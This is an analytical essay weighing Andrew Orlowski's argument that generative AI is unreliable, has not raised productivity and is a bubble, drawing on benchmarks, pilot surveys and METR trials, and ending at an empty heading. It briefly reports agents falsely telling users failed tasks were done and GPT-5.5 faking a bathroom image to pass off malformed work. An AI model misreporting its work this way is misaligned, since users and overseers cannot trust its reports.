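# Andrew Orlowski on generative AI's economic value and the AI investment bubble

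## Orlowski's argument and the view he opposes

Andrew Orlowski (born 1966) is a British technology journalist who has argued since at least 2017 that artificial intelligence will do much less for the economy than governments and investors expect. Since 2022 he has mainly criticised generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, video or code after training on large amounts of existing material. He thinks it is too unreliable to take over paid work, sees no sign that it makes businesses more productive, and regards the investment in it as a bubble. In a bubble, asset prices or investment rise well above what later earnings can justify, then fall sharply.

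The best-known generative systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are large language models (LLMs), which companies train to predict text. LLMs sometimes present a false statement, quotation or source as fact, which is called a hallucination. An AI agent is a model set up to carry out multi-step tasks using software tools, with little human direction. Productivity means output per hour worked, for a person, a firm or an economy.

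Orlowski (2025) describes his career in *About Andrew*. He worked as a software engineer before he became a journalist, started an investigative magazine in Manchester, and wrote for Private Eye in the 1990s. He helped The Register, a technology news site, grow from a staff of four to more than forty, and spent seven years covering the industry from San Francisco. He rose to executive editor, left in 2019 and became a Daily Telegraph columnist in 2021. He also writes for the online magazine spiked, which published *Andy the NPC is clueless about AI* (2026) under his name on 3 December.

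### The 2017 evidence

On 10 October 2017 Orlowski gave evidence to a House of Lords committee inquiry into AI. UK Parliament's *Academics and journalists give the 'big picture' on AI* (2017) lists three academics first, including the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, followed by Orlowski and two other journalists, Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times and Rory Cellan-Jones of the BBC.

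His argument that day, transcribed in the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*, was mostly about robots. He cited a paradox he credited to the roboticist Hans Moravec: a computer can fairly easily play games at an adult's level, but it is extremely hard to give a machine the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He said machine-learning researchers wanted clean data, while robotics engineers had to deal with the messy physical world. He argued that huge productivity gains would need huge leaps in automation, and he did not think machine learning was supplying those leaps. He knew of no self-driving truck that could park. He said expectations far exceeded what anyone could be seeing "in five or 10 years, at the very least".

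This reasoning does not apply to ChatGPT, which doesn't have to perform physical tasks such as parking. LLMs work on text, as do many office workers, so Orlowski needed a new reason to reach much the same conclusion about generative AI.

Other witnesses to this inquiry were also sceptical, although Orlowski says on his website that he was "the only sceptical voice". Shortly before Christmas the historian David Edgerton told the same committee that, without evidence to the contrary, one should assume most of the rhetoric was "reheated nonsense from a hundred years ago". He read out a 1963 speech in which Harold Wilson, then leader of the Labour Party, had warned that machines were about to assert their control over man. Edgerton thought Brexit would probably affect children's job prospects more than AI would. At the same session, the statistician David Spiegelhalter recalled the "utter puff"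 around the expert systems of thirty years earlier, though he called recent machine learning extraordinary. At Orlowski's own session, Viscount Ridley spoke of the "extreme scepticism of you three", though he admitted he was exaggerating.

A narrower claim would survive. Orlowski was probably the most sceptical of the three journalists: Cellan-Jones echoed him, but perhaps not "in so extreme a way". Edgerton's scepticism is also of a different kind, and arguably a sturdier one. Orlowski's depends on the machines falling short. Edgerton argued that any single technique has a small effect on an economy that uses a vast number of them, which could be true even of a technique that works perfectly. (The obvious reply is that a machine able to do most office tasks would not be a single technique in his sense.)

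### From pastiche to bubble

Orlowski published *We need to calm down about artificial intelligence* within days of ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. He called the software's output a pastiche of the material it was trained on. Its poems might rhyme and its sentences might be grammatical, he wrote, but it could not "understand anything at all". One of his examples was an answer stating that sharks and dolphins can fly. He also reported that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had temporarily banned answers from ChatGPT because they were often wrong, looked plausible and took no effort to produce.

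By March 2023 Orlowski was writing about jobs. *AI is not nearly as sophisticated as you think it is* cited Michael Cohen, a doctoral student who had told a House of Commons committee that he knew of no case where AI had replaced people "as opposed to augmenting what they do". That December, Orlowski (2023) complained in *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* that people in government had to believe LLMs could soon replace lawyers, journalists and doctors, even though the models regularly hallucinated.

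The investment theme became prominent later. On 15 July 2024, Orlowski discussed productivity and labour markets on the finance podcast Bubble Trouble, in the episode *AI Bubbles are Bursting with Andrew Orlowski*. According to the podcast's published summary, he compared the claims for AI with those once made for the metaverse and cryptocurrency. In January 2026, he combined his arguments in *2026 will be the year the AI bubble bursts*, writing that business trials had failed, that productivity had not leapt, and that he expected the boom to end within the year. He repeated the case on 20 February in The Daily Sceptic's podcast episode *Bursting the AI Bubble* (2026), where he also explained why nobody should expect data centres in space.

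The boom consists largely of capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets, in this case mainly data centres and the chips in them. A company deducts that cost from its profits gradually over the asset's useful life, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. Orlowski thinks an "incestuous web" of circular deals keeps the bubble inflated. In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products.

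### How the claims fit together

Put in order, the columns make a chain:

1. Generative systems imitate their training material without understanding it.
2. So they make mistakes that nobody can predict.
3. So a business cannot give them a worker's job.
4. So productivity does not rise.
5. So investors cannot earn back what they have spent.

The claim about understanding matters less to the argument than its place at the top suggests. If a business can measure how often a system gets things wrong, it need not care whether the system understands anything. The claim does matter for forecasting. If mistakes come from a lack of understanding, a bigger model of the same kind should keep making them. Without that premise, blunders from 2022 are not a guide to how systems will perform in 2026.

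Whether a machine that makes mistakes can still do paid work depends on how long the mistakes take to catch. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes, checking the machine's version takes c minutes, and the machine gets a share e of its attempts wrong, after which the person does the task from scratch. Using the machine then takes c + eT minutes on average, so it saves time whenever e is less than 1 − c/T. If an hour's task takes ten minutes to check, the machine saves time as long as it fails less than five times in six. If checking takes fifty minutes, it has to fail less than once in six. This calculation favours the machine, since it assumes that the checker catches every mistake and that the machine costs nothing to use. Stack Overflow had trouble with checking because wrong answers looked right and arrived faster than volunteers could read them. Unpredictable mistakes also make checking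 slower, because somebody has to check everything if nobody knows where the mistakes will be.

The step from jobs to productivity looks like the weakest in Orlowski's argument. Output per hour rises when the same people get more done, even if nobody loses a job. Orlowski quoted Cohen's distinction between replacing and augmenting in support of his case, but software that only augments workers can still raise productivity. O'Connor described an example to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in 2017. A law firm that would once have had 20 junior lawyers read every page before a merger had built software to pick out the worrying passages for senior lawyers. The software made no final decision, but the firm presumably still did the work in far fewer hours. Orlowski therefore needs a separate claim, that this sort of help is too small or too expensive to show up in the figures. His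 evidence for that is the record of failed pilot projects, and arguments about pastiche or understanding can't settle it.

The last step does not follow on its own either. An AI company could make money from people who enjoy its chatbot at home without raising national productivity. A useful project can also struggle financially. The Channel Tunnel works but had to be recapitalised twice, as John Thornhill recalled in *AI's double bubble trouble*, a Financial Times column of October 2025.

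Orlowski has two arguments about the money that don't depend on the earlier steps. One is that circular deals make demand look bigger than it is. The other is that American firms bet everything on computing power while DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built a model for a fraction of the cost. Either could be true of a technology that works very well, so his case for a bubble can hold even if his case about reliability fails. But the DeepSeek argument fits poorly with the rest of his reasoning, because a cheaper rival that hurts OpenAI's investors also makes the software cheaper for every business that wants to use it, and that makes a rise in productivity more likely.

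### What he grants

Orlowski accepts that the technology has some uses. In the December 2022 column he praised machine learning for upscaling old film to high definition by guessing what the glitches are and filling in the gaps. He called it a useful tool in some technical fields, though an expensive one that may be no more efficient than older methods. A few months later he allowed that ChatGPT could summarise and translate text "with moderate success". He had told the Lords that automation was making "great advances little by little every year".

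Orlowski concedes more with the film example than he seems to notice. He attributes the success partly to the fact that the software does not know whether it is processing a picture or a text, so his own example shows that a system with no understanding can do a skilled job well. The remaining dispute is over how much work of that kind there is and whether it is worth the capital spending.

### Why the powerful believe in it

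Orlowski thinks the evidence is poor, but many ministers, editors and investors read it differently. He offered a partial explanation to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in 2017. He said the technology industry usually pushes its stories at journalists, but the AI story had started with opinion formers who wanted to talk about employment. He agreed with O'Connor that it took off because middle-class jobs were now under threat. He also said journalists had been "very complicit" in creating a fantasy world.

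His later columns are harsher. In 2022 he compared reporters to courtiers admiring the emperor's clothes. In March 2023 he described AI as a modern religion that had taken hold of the policy class, and said any ambitious young civil servant had to have a view on it. By December a Whitehall insider had told him that questioning the progress of AI would end a career there. Orlowski added that people who fear AI and people who worship it are both certain that artificial general intelligence, a machine with human-level abilities, is on its way, so on his account warnings about AI also promote it.

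Some of this may well be right, but it isn't evidence about the technology, because an official who praises AI to get promoted may be praising something that works. The same kind of explanation fits the sceptics. Orlowski told the Lords that The Register's readers were "naturally sceptical", and a columnist with readers like that has an incentive to be sceptical too.

The account gives readers grounds to discount testimony. The best example is from 2017, when Orlowski said that a much-quoted report on automation and jobs drew on a 2011 book by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, and that their next book then quoted the report. He compared this to a fraud in which people keep signing cheques on accounts with no money in them. If he had the citations right, readers should count those works as closer to one source than to three, though that doesn't settle whether the source was correct.

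### The case against him

An opponent can accept nearly all of Orlowski's examples and still argue that the problems they show are temporary. On this view, models will make fewer errors as they improve, and revenue will come once businesses have reorganised around what the models can do, which takes years.

Orlowski's complaints give some support to the claim about errors. In December 2022 he was laughing at flying dolphins. In January 2026 he objected that agents failed 65 to 70 per cent of office tasks, which means they completed about a third. The standard he holds the systems to has risen a long way in three years, which would be hard to explain if they were only producing better pastiche.

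The claim about delay came up in 2017, when Lord Hollick asked why years of investment in computers had not raised productivity. O'Connor answered that the gains from a big new technology may lag because people need time to work out how best to use it. Ridley then brought up Amara's law, which says that people overestimate a technology's impact in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. He suggested that the journalists might be right in 10 years and Wooldridge in 20. Cellan-Jones called that "entirely possible". Ferguson (2025), in *The AI Bubble*, cites an expert panel's median forecast that AI will assist with more than 18 per cent of American work hours by 2030.

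If that happens, a good deal of money should follow. Those who expect it often point to run-rate revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, because last year's total understates a company that is growing fast. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, argues from the investors themselves. They expect an enormous return over a long period, he says in *AI's double bubble trouble*, and "These people are not stupid". Here Orlowski's account of elite belief does have a use, since Schmidt is asking his audience to trust the judgement of people who, if Orlowski is right, are following a fashion. (In 2023 Orlowski had named Schmidt as one of those who talk up AI to the policy world.)

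The appeal to delay cannot be tested unless it comes with a date, because it can excuse missing productivity in any year. An enthusiast could have used Amara's law to defend the metaverse in 2021. Delay is also a problem for the people paying for AI, even if the technology eventually proves useful, because data centres depreciate whether or not they have customers. If businesses need ten years to learn to use AI well, the companies that bought chips in 2025 may have to replace them before the revenue comes in.

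## Are the systems too unreliable for paid work?

Orlowski's case on reliability combines three claims: models make mistakes, the mistakes come from the method itself, and so progress will not remove them. AI companies concede the first. The third does not follow from the second, because a method that always makes some mistakes may still make fewer every year.

### Why models state falsehoods

An LLM learns what plausible writing looks like by learning to predict text. When a fact appears often in that text, such as the capital of France, the plausible answer is nearly always true. But when the fact is a paragraph number in an obscure court judgment, dozens of numbers look equally plausible. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a model can't tell false statements from facts, its training will lead it to produce some false ones.

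Later training could teach a model to admit doubt, but the usual scoring discourages that. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt. If a wrong answer instead loses k points, a model with probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) on average by guessing, which is positive only when p is above k/(1 + k). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. Kalai and his colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) to penalise wrong answers.

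Their remedy needs a model whose confidence matches its accuracy, and the evidence that models can do this is mixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites findings that larger models judge their own confidence reasonably well on multiple-choice questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) holds that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. Developers can also give a model a search tool to find sources, a calculator to do sums, or a second model to review its work. All of these can fail, as search did when a British police force used Microsoft's Copilot.

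The best support for "built into the method" is a proof by Ziwei Xu and colleagues, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also summarises. They define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's answers and the correct ones, and prove that every LLM will hallucinate on some possible inputs. So Orlowski is right if he means that the error rate will never be zero. But because the proof covers all possible inputs, it doesn't establish a minimum error rate for the invoices or emails a particular business handles.

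### The first step fallacy

Orlowski also draws on the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to argue against expecting steady improvement. Dreyfus criticised AI research for decades and often accused it of a "first step fallacy", a term he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that an early success is the first step towards the goal. Climbing a hill brings a person closer to the sky, but it gives them no reason to think they can walk there.

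This is a good objection to extrapolating from a demonstration, but a weaker one to extrapolating from a long series of measurements. Extrapolation becomes reasonable when scores keep rising on the same test, the test measures the work people care about rather than an easier substitute, and developers cannot have trained on the answers. It also helps if systems keep overcoming obstacles that sceptics named in advance. Even then, the last improvements might be harder than the earlier ones. But Dreyfus's argument only removes a reason for confidence, and Orlowski's third claim requires a reason to expect failure.

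### What agents can do in an office

The closest thing to a measurement in Orlowski's January 2026 column is his claim that agents failed 65 to 70 per cent of office tasks in a Carnegie Mellon "survey". The figure matches a benchmark from that university, which tested AI agents rather than surveying people. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulated a software firm with internal websites and 175 tasks in areas such as programming, finance and personnel. Agents could message colleagues played by another AI model. The best agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3 per cent of the tasks, at an average cost of about $4 each. Orlowski's range slightly understates the failure rates, because the lowest for any agent tested was 69.7 per cent.

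Some of the failures were basic. One agent could not close a welcome pop-up. Another could not find the right person on the chat system, so it renamed a different user. Agents did better at software engineering than at administrative and financial tasks that most people would find easier, which is a problem for anyone hoping to automate ordinary office work. However, Xu and colleagues could not afford to test human professionals, so nobody knows how a competent employee would score.

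The figure was also becoming outdated by the time Orlowski used it. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports new results on a comparable test of 690 tasks involving email, calendars and customer records. GPT-4, the best agent in March 2024, had completed 43 per cent of the tasks, while Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7 per cent in June 2026. Harmful mistakes, such as emailing the wrong person, fell from 26 per cent of tasks to 1.9 per cent.

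That comparison slightly favours the newer model. Styles and Miller had corrected unfair questions in the meantime, and when they ran GPT-4 on both versions, the corrections alone raised its score by eight points. The answers have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training, and the test inbox holds 500 emails, while a real one has thousands. Still, these problems seem far too small to explain the difference between 97.7 per cent and roughly a third.

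Agents do much worse on whole commissions. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects. Less than eight months later, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Fable 5. This is close to the evidence needed to answer a charge of the first step fallacy, since the work is real, humans judge it and the rate is climbing fast. But the best agent still fell short on about five projects in six.

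Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also tested AI models on its own staff's work. Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) summed up the result in *The Epoch Brief* as "not yet". Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 per cent of the available marks on average. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models did not meet the organisation's standard for an employee either.

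So the claim that "agents fail most office tasks" is out of date for short, well-defined tasks but still true for commissions that a client would have to accept as finished. Even much higher scores wouldn't show that agents can do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that benchmark tasks are fairly self-contained, and a profession involves more than a set of such tasks.

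### Arithmetic, clocks and cars

Orlowski also wrote in January 2026 that GPT-5, released the previous August, still could not do basic arithmetic, solve logic puzzles or read analogue clocks. Research gives some support to his claim about clocks. Fu, González and colleagues (2025) found in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* that GPT-4.1 was improving, but questioned whether it could cope with unfamiliar clocks. In *State Beyond Appearance* (2026), published three months after his column, Gemini 3.1 Pro read only 22 per cent of clean test clocks to within a minute.

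The same experiment is evidence that the method is not to blame. A small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored 16.8 per cent unmodified and 67.2 per cent after the researchers applied their technique for improving dial reading. Fu and colleagues also thought the likely cause was a shortage of training pictures showing clocks at different times. By November 2026 *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) was using GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, alongside a specialised clock reader, to judge whether AI-generated clocks showed the right time. Researchers would be unlikely to use these models as judges if they expected them to misread most clocks.

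Orlowski's case is much weaker on mathematics. In December 2022 he quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who said that ChatGPT struggled with "maths, logic, reliability" and other kinds of reasoning. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. It also says the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Open problems have no published solutions to imitate, so this is hard to reconcile with Orlowski's view that generative systems only produce pastiche.

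The model is still not dependable at everything. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes a task. A system can be brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at office software, so it is a mistake to infer general competence from a maths score. Orlowski made the same kind of mistake when he inferred general incompetence from a clock face.

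In 2022 Marcus also listed five things he doubted AI would manage by 2029, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and translating published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI has improved very quickly at the skills needed to translate proofs. Cooking requires a capable robot, and progress with text is little evidence of progress in robotics.

Orlowski's record on physical machines is mixed as well. In *Self-driving cars are going nowhere*, he argued that there was no evidence consumers had ever wanted driverless cars. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, provides a tiny share of all car journeys, but by April 2025 people were paying for more than 250,000 of its driverless rides a week.

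### The failures on his list

The January column opens with several embarrassing incidents. Four of them have primary sources or detailed first-hand accounts, and Orlowski's version of each makes AI look worse than those sources do.

Orlowski wrote that West Midlands Police used AI in the report behind the ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters at Aston Villa, and that the report cited violence at matches that had never been played. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, confirms in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that the report mentioned one fictitious match, against West Ham, which a police interviewee traced to a Copilot search. According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, the chief constable first denied using AI and later admitted it to MPs. But Cooke listed eight inaccuracies and linked only this one to AI. He blamed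 confirmation bias for the force overstating the case against the fans. The report was dated 24 October 2025, eight days after the safety group had advised the ban, though the group planned to rely on it when reconsidering.

The Scottish case is weaker still. Orlowski first says that the Scottish courts used AI "to disastrous effects", then says only that a judge was suspected of using it in his ruling on the nurse Sandie Peggie. The judgment did contain a false quotation, which Employment Tribunals (Scotland)'s *Peggie v Fife Health Board and another Certificate of Correction* (2025) replaced, and Baker McKenzie (2026) counts 11 further changes on 23 December. According to Scottish Legal News' *Judge Kemp denies use of AI in Peggie judgment*, the tribunal president's office made enquiries and was satisfied that the judge had not used generative AI. The false quotations came from correspondence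 with a judicial colleague. Nobody has explained where the colleague got them, so AI may have been involved, but the case isn't an established AI failure.

Orlowski cites a real failure by Deloitte but gets the refund wrong. The firm gave the Australian government a report containing an invented court quotation and references to academic papers that do not exist. Orlowski says it agreed to refund A$440,000, but that was the value of the whole contract. CFO Dive reports a refund of just over A$97,000. Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department and accepted that its "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

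Orlowski says the Wall Street Journal's AI vending machine gave away PlayStations and ordered guns and live fish. In Joanna Stern's story for the paper, republished by To Vima, the agent gave away one PlayStation, ordered one fish and offered to buy stun guns. It ended up more than $1,000 in the red. Anthropic had set up the experiment as a stress test, and nearly 70 journalists tried to trick the agent, one of them over more than 140 messages. Orlowski can fairly reply that real shops have dishonest customers too. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shops in the company's own offices had largely stopped having loss-making weeks, although they still needed a great deal of human help.

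In both the police and Deloitte cases, an AI system hallucinated a statement and somebody passed it on, though a few minutes of checking would have shown it was false.

### When an unreliable worker is worth having

The Remote Labor Index includes real project prices, which can be compared with the cost of an agent's errors and of checking for them. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the 240 projects are worth a little over $140,000, or about $583 each. Suppose a client tries Fable 5 first and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. At a success rate of 15.8 per cent, the client saves an average of about $92 per project before paying for the agent. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, and a client who spent all of that would lose about $58 per project before the cost of checking the work. If checking costs another $50, the agent has to succeed about 34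 per cent of the time for the client to break even.

For small office tasks, by contrast, using an agent can save money. On WorkBench, Fable 5 cost about 36 cents a task and failed 2.3 per cent of the time. If a person on $30 an hour needs five minutes to do the same task, their time costs $2.50. If they need one minute to approve the agent's work before it takes effect, that costs 50 cents. Using the agent then costs about 91 cents a task, including the tasks that the person has to redo, which is a saving of nearly two-thirds.

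Skipping the approval would save another 50 cents a task. With harmful mistakes in 1.9 per cent of tasks, that is worthwhile only if the average harmful mistake costs less than about $26. A meeting booked in the wrong slot might cost less than that, but a confidential email sent to the wrong client would cost far more. Whether an agent can safely work without approval therefore depends on the task as well as the error rate.

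Checking is easiest in mathematics, where a computer can verify a formal proof, so a model can fail repeatedly and still be valuable if it succeeds once. Most paid work has no comparable automatic check. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its freelance projects, but it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.3 per cent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but anyone who opened the 3D model would have seen that it was malformed.

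Agents' own reports are no substitute either. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose experience of a piece of software was out of date because the software had changed. When the documentation was incomplete, these agents succeeded in 23 per cent of tasks, compared with 63 per cent for agents with no experience, and they told users that the failed tasks were done. This kind of mistake best supports Orlowski's complaint that nobody can predict where errors will occur.

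## Has generative AI raised productivity?

Orlowski's early claims about AI at work were about jobs. In December 2022 he wrote that forecasts of vanishing white-collar work "look like a fantasy" and that AI had not replaced a single radiologist. A few months later he quoted a witness who told MPs that AI only helps people with what they do. In January 2026 he turned to business results, arguing that most corporate AI projects had failed and that the "huge leaps in business productivity" that would justify the spending were not happening.

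Only the later claims are about productivity, which can rise without anyone losing a job. If AI helps radiologists read scans faster and doctors order more scans as a result, a hospital may even need to hire more radiologists.

### The failed pilots

Orlowski cited an IBM survey of 2,000 businesses as showing that three out of four AI projects had failed. IBM (2025) and Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries between February and April 2025. The executives reported that 25 per cent of their AI initiatives had delivered the expected return on investment "over the last few years". The other 75 per cent would include a project that promised a 20 per cent return and delivered 12 per cent, and presumably one that had only just started. The question also covered AI in general, including older kinds of machine learning. When IBM asked about generative AI specifically, 52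 per cent of the executives said they were getting value from it beyond cost savings.

Other answers support Orlowski's argument more than the one he used. Only 16 per cent of the initiatives had spread across the whole company. Sixty-four per cent of the executives admitted that fear of falling behind pushes them to invest in some technologies before they understand their value, which is close to his account of AI as a fashion among the powerful. IBM sells AI systems and advice on using them, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate its customers' disappointment, although a client who finds AI difficult may buy more advice.

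Orlowski's Microsoft example is weaker. He wrote that the company had put its Copilot assistant into every product, then cut its sales targets in December 2025 because "almost nobody" had used the software. The story came from Holmes's *Microsoft Lowers Sales Staff’s Growth Targets For Newer AI Software*, published by the technology news site The Information. The Decoder's *Microsoft pushes back on report claiming it cut AI sales targets* repeats some of Holmes's numbers, but these are for Azure Foundry, a platform for building agents, and not for Copilot. In one American unit, fewer than a fifth of salespeople had reached a target of 50 per cent growth. Another group's target reportedly fell from 100 per cent to 50.

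Tech.co's *Microsoft Cuts AI Software Sales Goals Amid Low Demand* quotes Microsoft's reply that it had "not lowered sales quotas or targets". Microsoft also accused The Information of confusing quotas with growth. TechRadar's *Microsoft denies reports of lower AI sales targets* points out that the company did not deny adjusting its growth expectations, so the report may well be accurate. But missed targets do not show that almost nobody uses the product, since a salesperson whose sales grew by 40 per cent would have missed the 50 per cent target.

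A better-known statistic came from NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that about 5 per cent of AI pilots achieved "rapid revenue acceleration" and that the vast majority had little or no measurable effect on profit and loss. Two days later, *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI* (Nolan, 2025) described a study claiming that 95 per cent of companies saw no returns, and linked it to a fall in technology shares. This is a stronger claim, because a pilot can be useful without measurably affecting profit. A tool that saves an accounts department two days a month raises output per hour, even though it will not accelerate revenue and its effect may not be detectable in the company's profits.

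The sample was also small for such a precise-sounding number. According to Virtualization Review (2025), the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, held 52 interviews and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences. (Fortune gave the figures as 150 interviews and 350 employees.) If the 5 per cent referred to the organisations interviewed, that would be two or three of them. The researchers blamed poor integration and "learning gaps" inside companies, not the quality of the models. NANDA builds infrastructure for networks of AI agents, so a diagnosis of poor integration suits its work. Still, few of the companies they studied could point to money earned, which supports Orlowski's view, at least for early 2025.

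### Trials with programmers

Executives who report being pleased with a tool cannot observe how long the same work would have taken without it. Researchers can estimate that by withholding the tool at random. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this with experienced open-source programmers in early 2025. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. One participant, Domenic, was working on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser's engine.

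The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI but, according to the blogger Philipp Dubach, they thought it had made them 20 per cent faster. This is a reason to doubt people who say that AI saves them time.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, were quite different:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
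|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of them who came back | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the raw data don't establish a speed-up. But METR thinks the true effect is probably larger than its estimates, because developers had started to avoid the half of the experiment without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged developers from taking part.

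*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated an average speed-up of 6 per cent from the later data, and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers withheld a fifth of their work, and AI would have halved the time it took, the average saving would be 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 50, or about 15 per cent. Nobody knows the real share or the real saving, and the first trial gave reason to doubt developers' expectations that AI will help. But withholding such work fairly clearly biases the estimate downwards, and the slowdown had probably gone by the time Orlowski wrote his January column.

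Workers' own estimates of AI's benefits have meanwhile risen. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI changed the value of their work, and their typical answer was a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. They also said they worked about three times as fast. The reported gain in speed may exceed the gain in value because people use AI for jobs that were not worth doing before. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

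### From faster tasks to faster companies

An AI tool can make programmers much faster at coding but speed up a company's software development far less, because coding is only part of the work. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25 to 35 per cent of software development, and the rest is work such as planning, review and testing. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes 1/(1 − s + s/k) times as fast. If coding is 30 per cent of the work and AI doubles its speed, development becomes 18 per cent faster. Even if coding took no time at all, development would be only 43 per cent faster. These gains shrink if the extra code needs more review.

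So heavy use doesn't imply a large gain. Dubach cites a survey of 121,000 developers at more than 450 companies, in which 92.6 per cent used AI coding tools at least monthly. The share of code that AI writes is a slightly better guide to how much companies rely on it, and it varies widely. METR put Claude Code's share of commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the main site where programmers store their work, at about 4 per cent in early 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions the month before. That figure comes from a company describing its own product, and it doesn't measure productivity, since a company could add twice as much code to its products without making them twice as useful.

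METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a more informative outside check on whether AI is speeding up the company's research. METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, with access to internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

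Taken at face value, those numbers mean that AI alone multiplied the pace by roughly 1.7. If coding were 35 per cent of the work, even instant coding would give a factor of only 1.54, so either AI is helping with much more of the research than code, or the estimate is too high. It could be too high, since the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other developers' models included, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR took no payment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

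Even so, this is hard to reconcile with the view that AI does nothing for the businesses using it. But Anthropic is a very favourable case because its staff know the tools better than anyone, a computer can check much of their work, and they can use models that nobody else has. An insurer or a council would be foolish to budget for the same gain.

### Users and jobs

Adoption has been extremely fast. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in 2023, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion across its products. This is another seller's figure, and the two numbers don't cover quite the same thing, but no plausible correction would change the conclusion that many people want the software. A user count doesn't measure hours of use, since someone who asks for a recipe on Sunday counts the same as a lawyer who drafts with ChatGPT all day.

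The employment data are harder to interpret. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) sets strong American productivity beside weak hiring. Companies using AI in place of new recruits would produce that combination, and school-leavers and graduates would be affected first, because a company can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. Nervous employers with rising costs would produce it too. In Britain, business groups were complaining in November 2026 about the cost of doing business and about smaller firms that had stopped investing. To separate the explanations, an economist would have to look within companies rather than at national hiring figures, and compare young workers in jobs that AI can do with older colleagues and with young workers in jobs it can't.

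For the same reason, neither a fall in entry-level hiring nor the continued employment of radiologists would be enough to show whether Orlowski is right. He was right to mock the idea that white-collar work was about to vanish in 2022.

### The national figures

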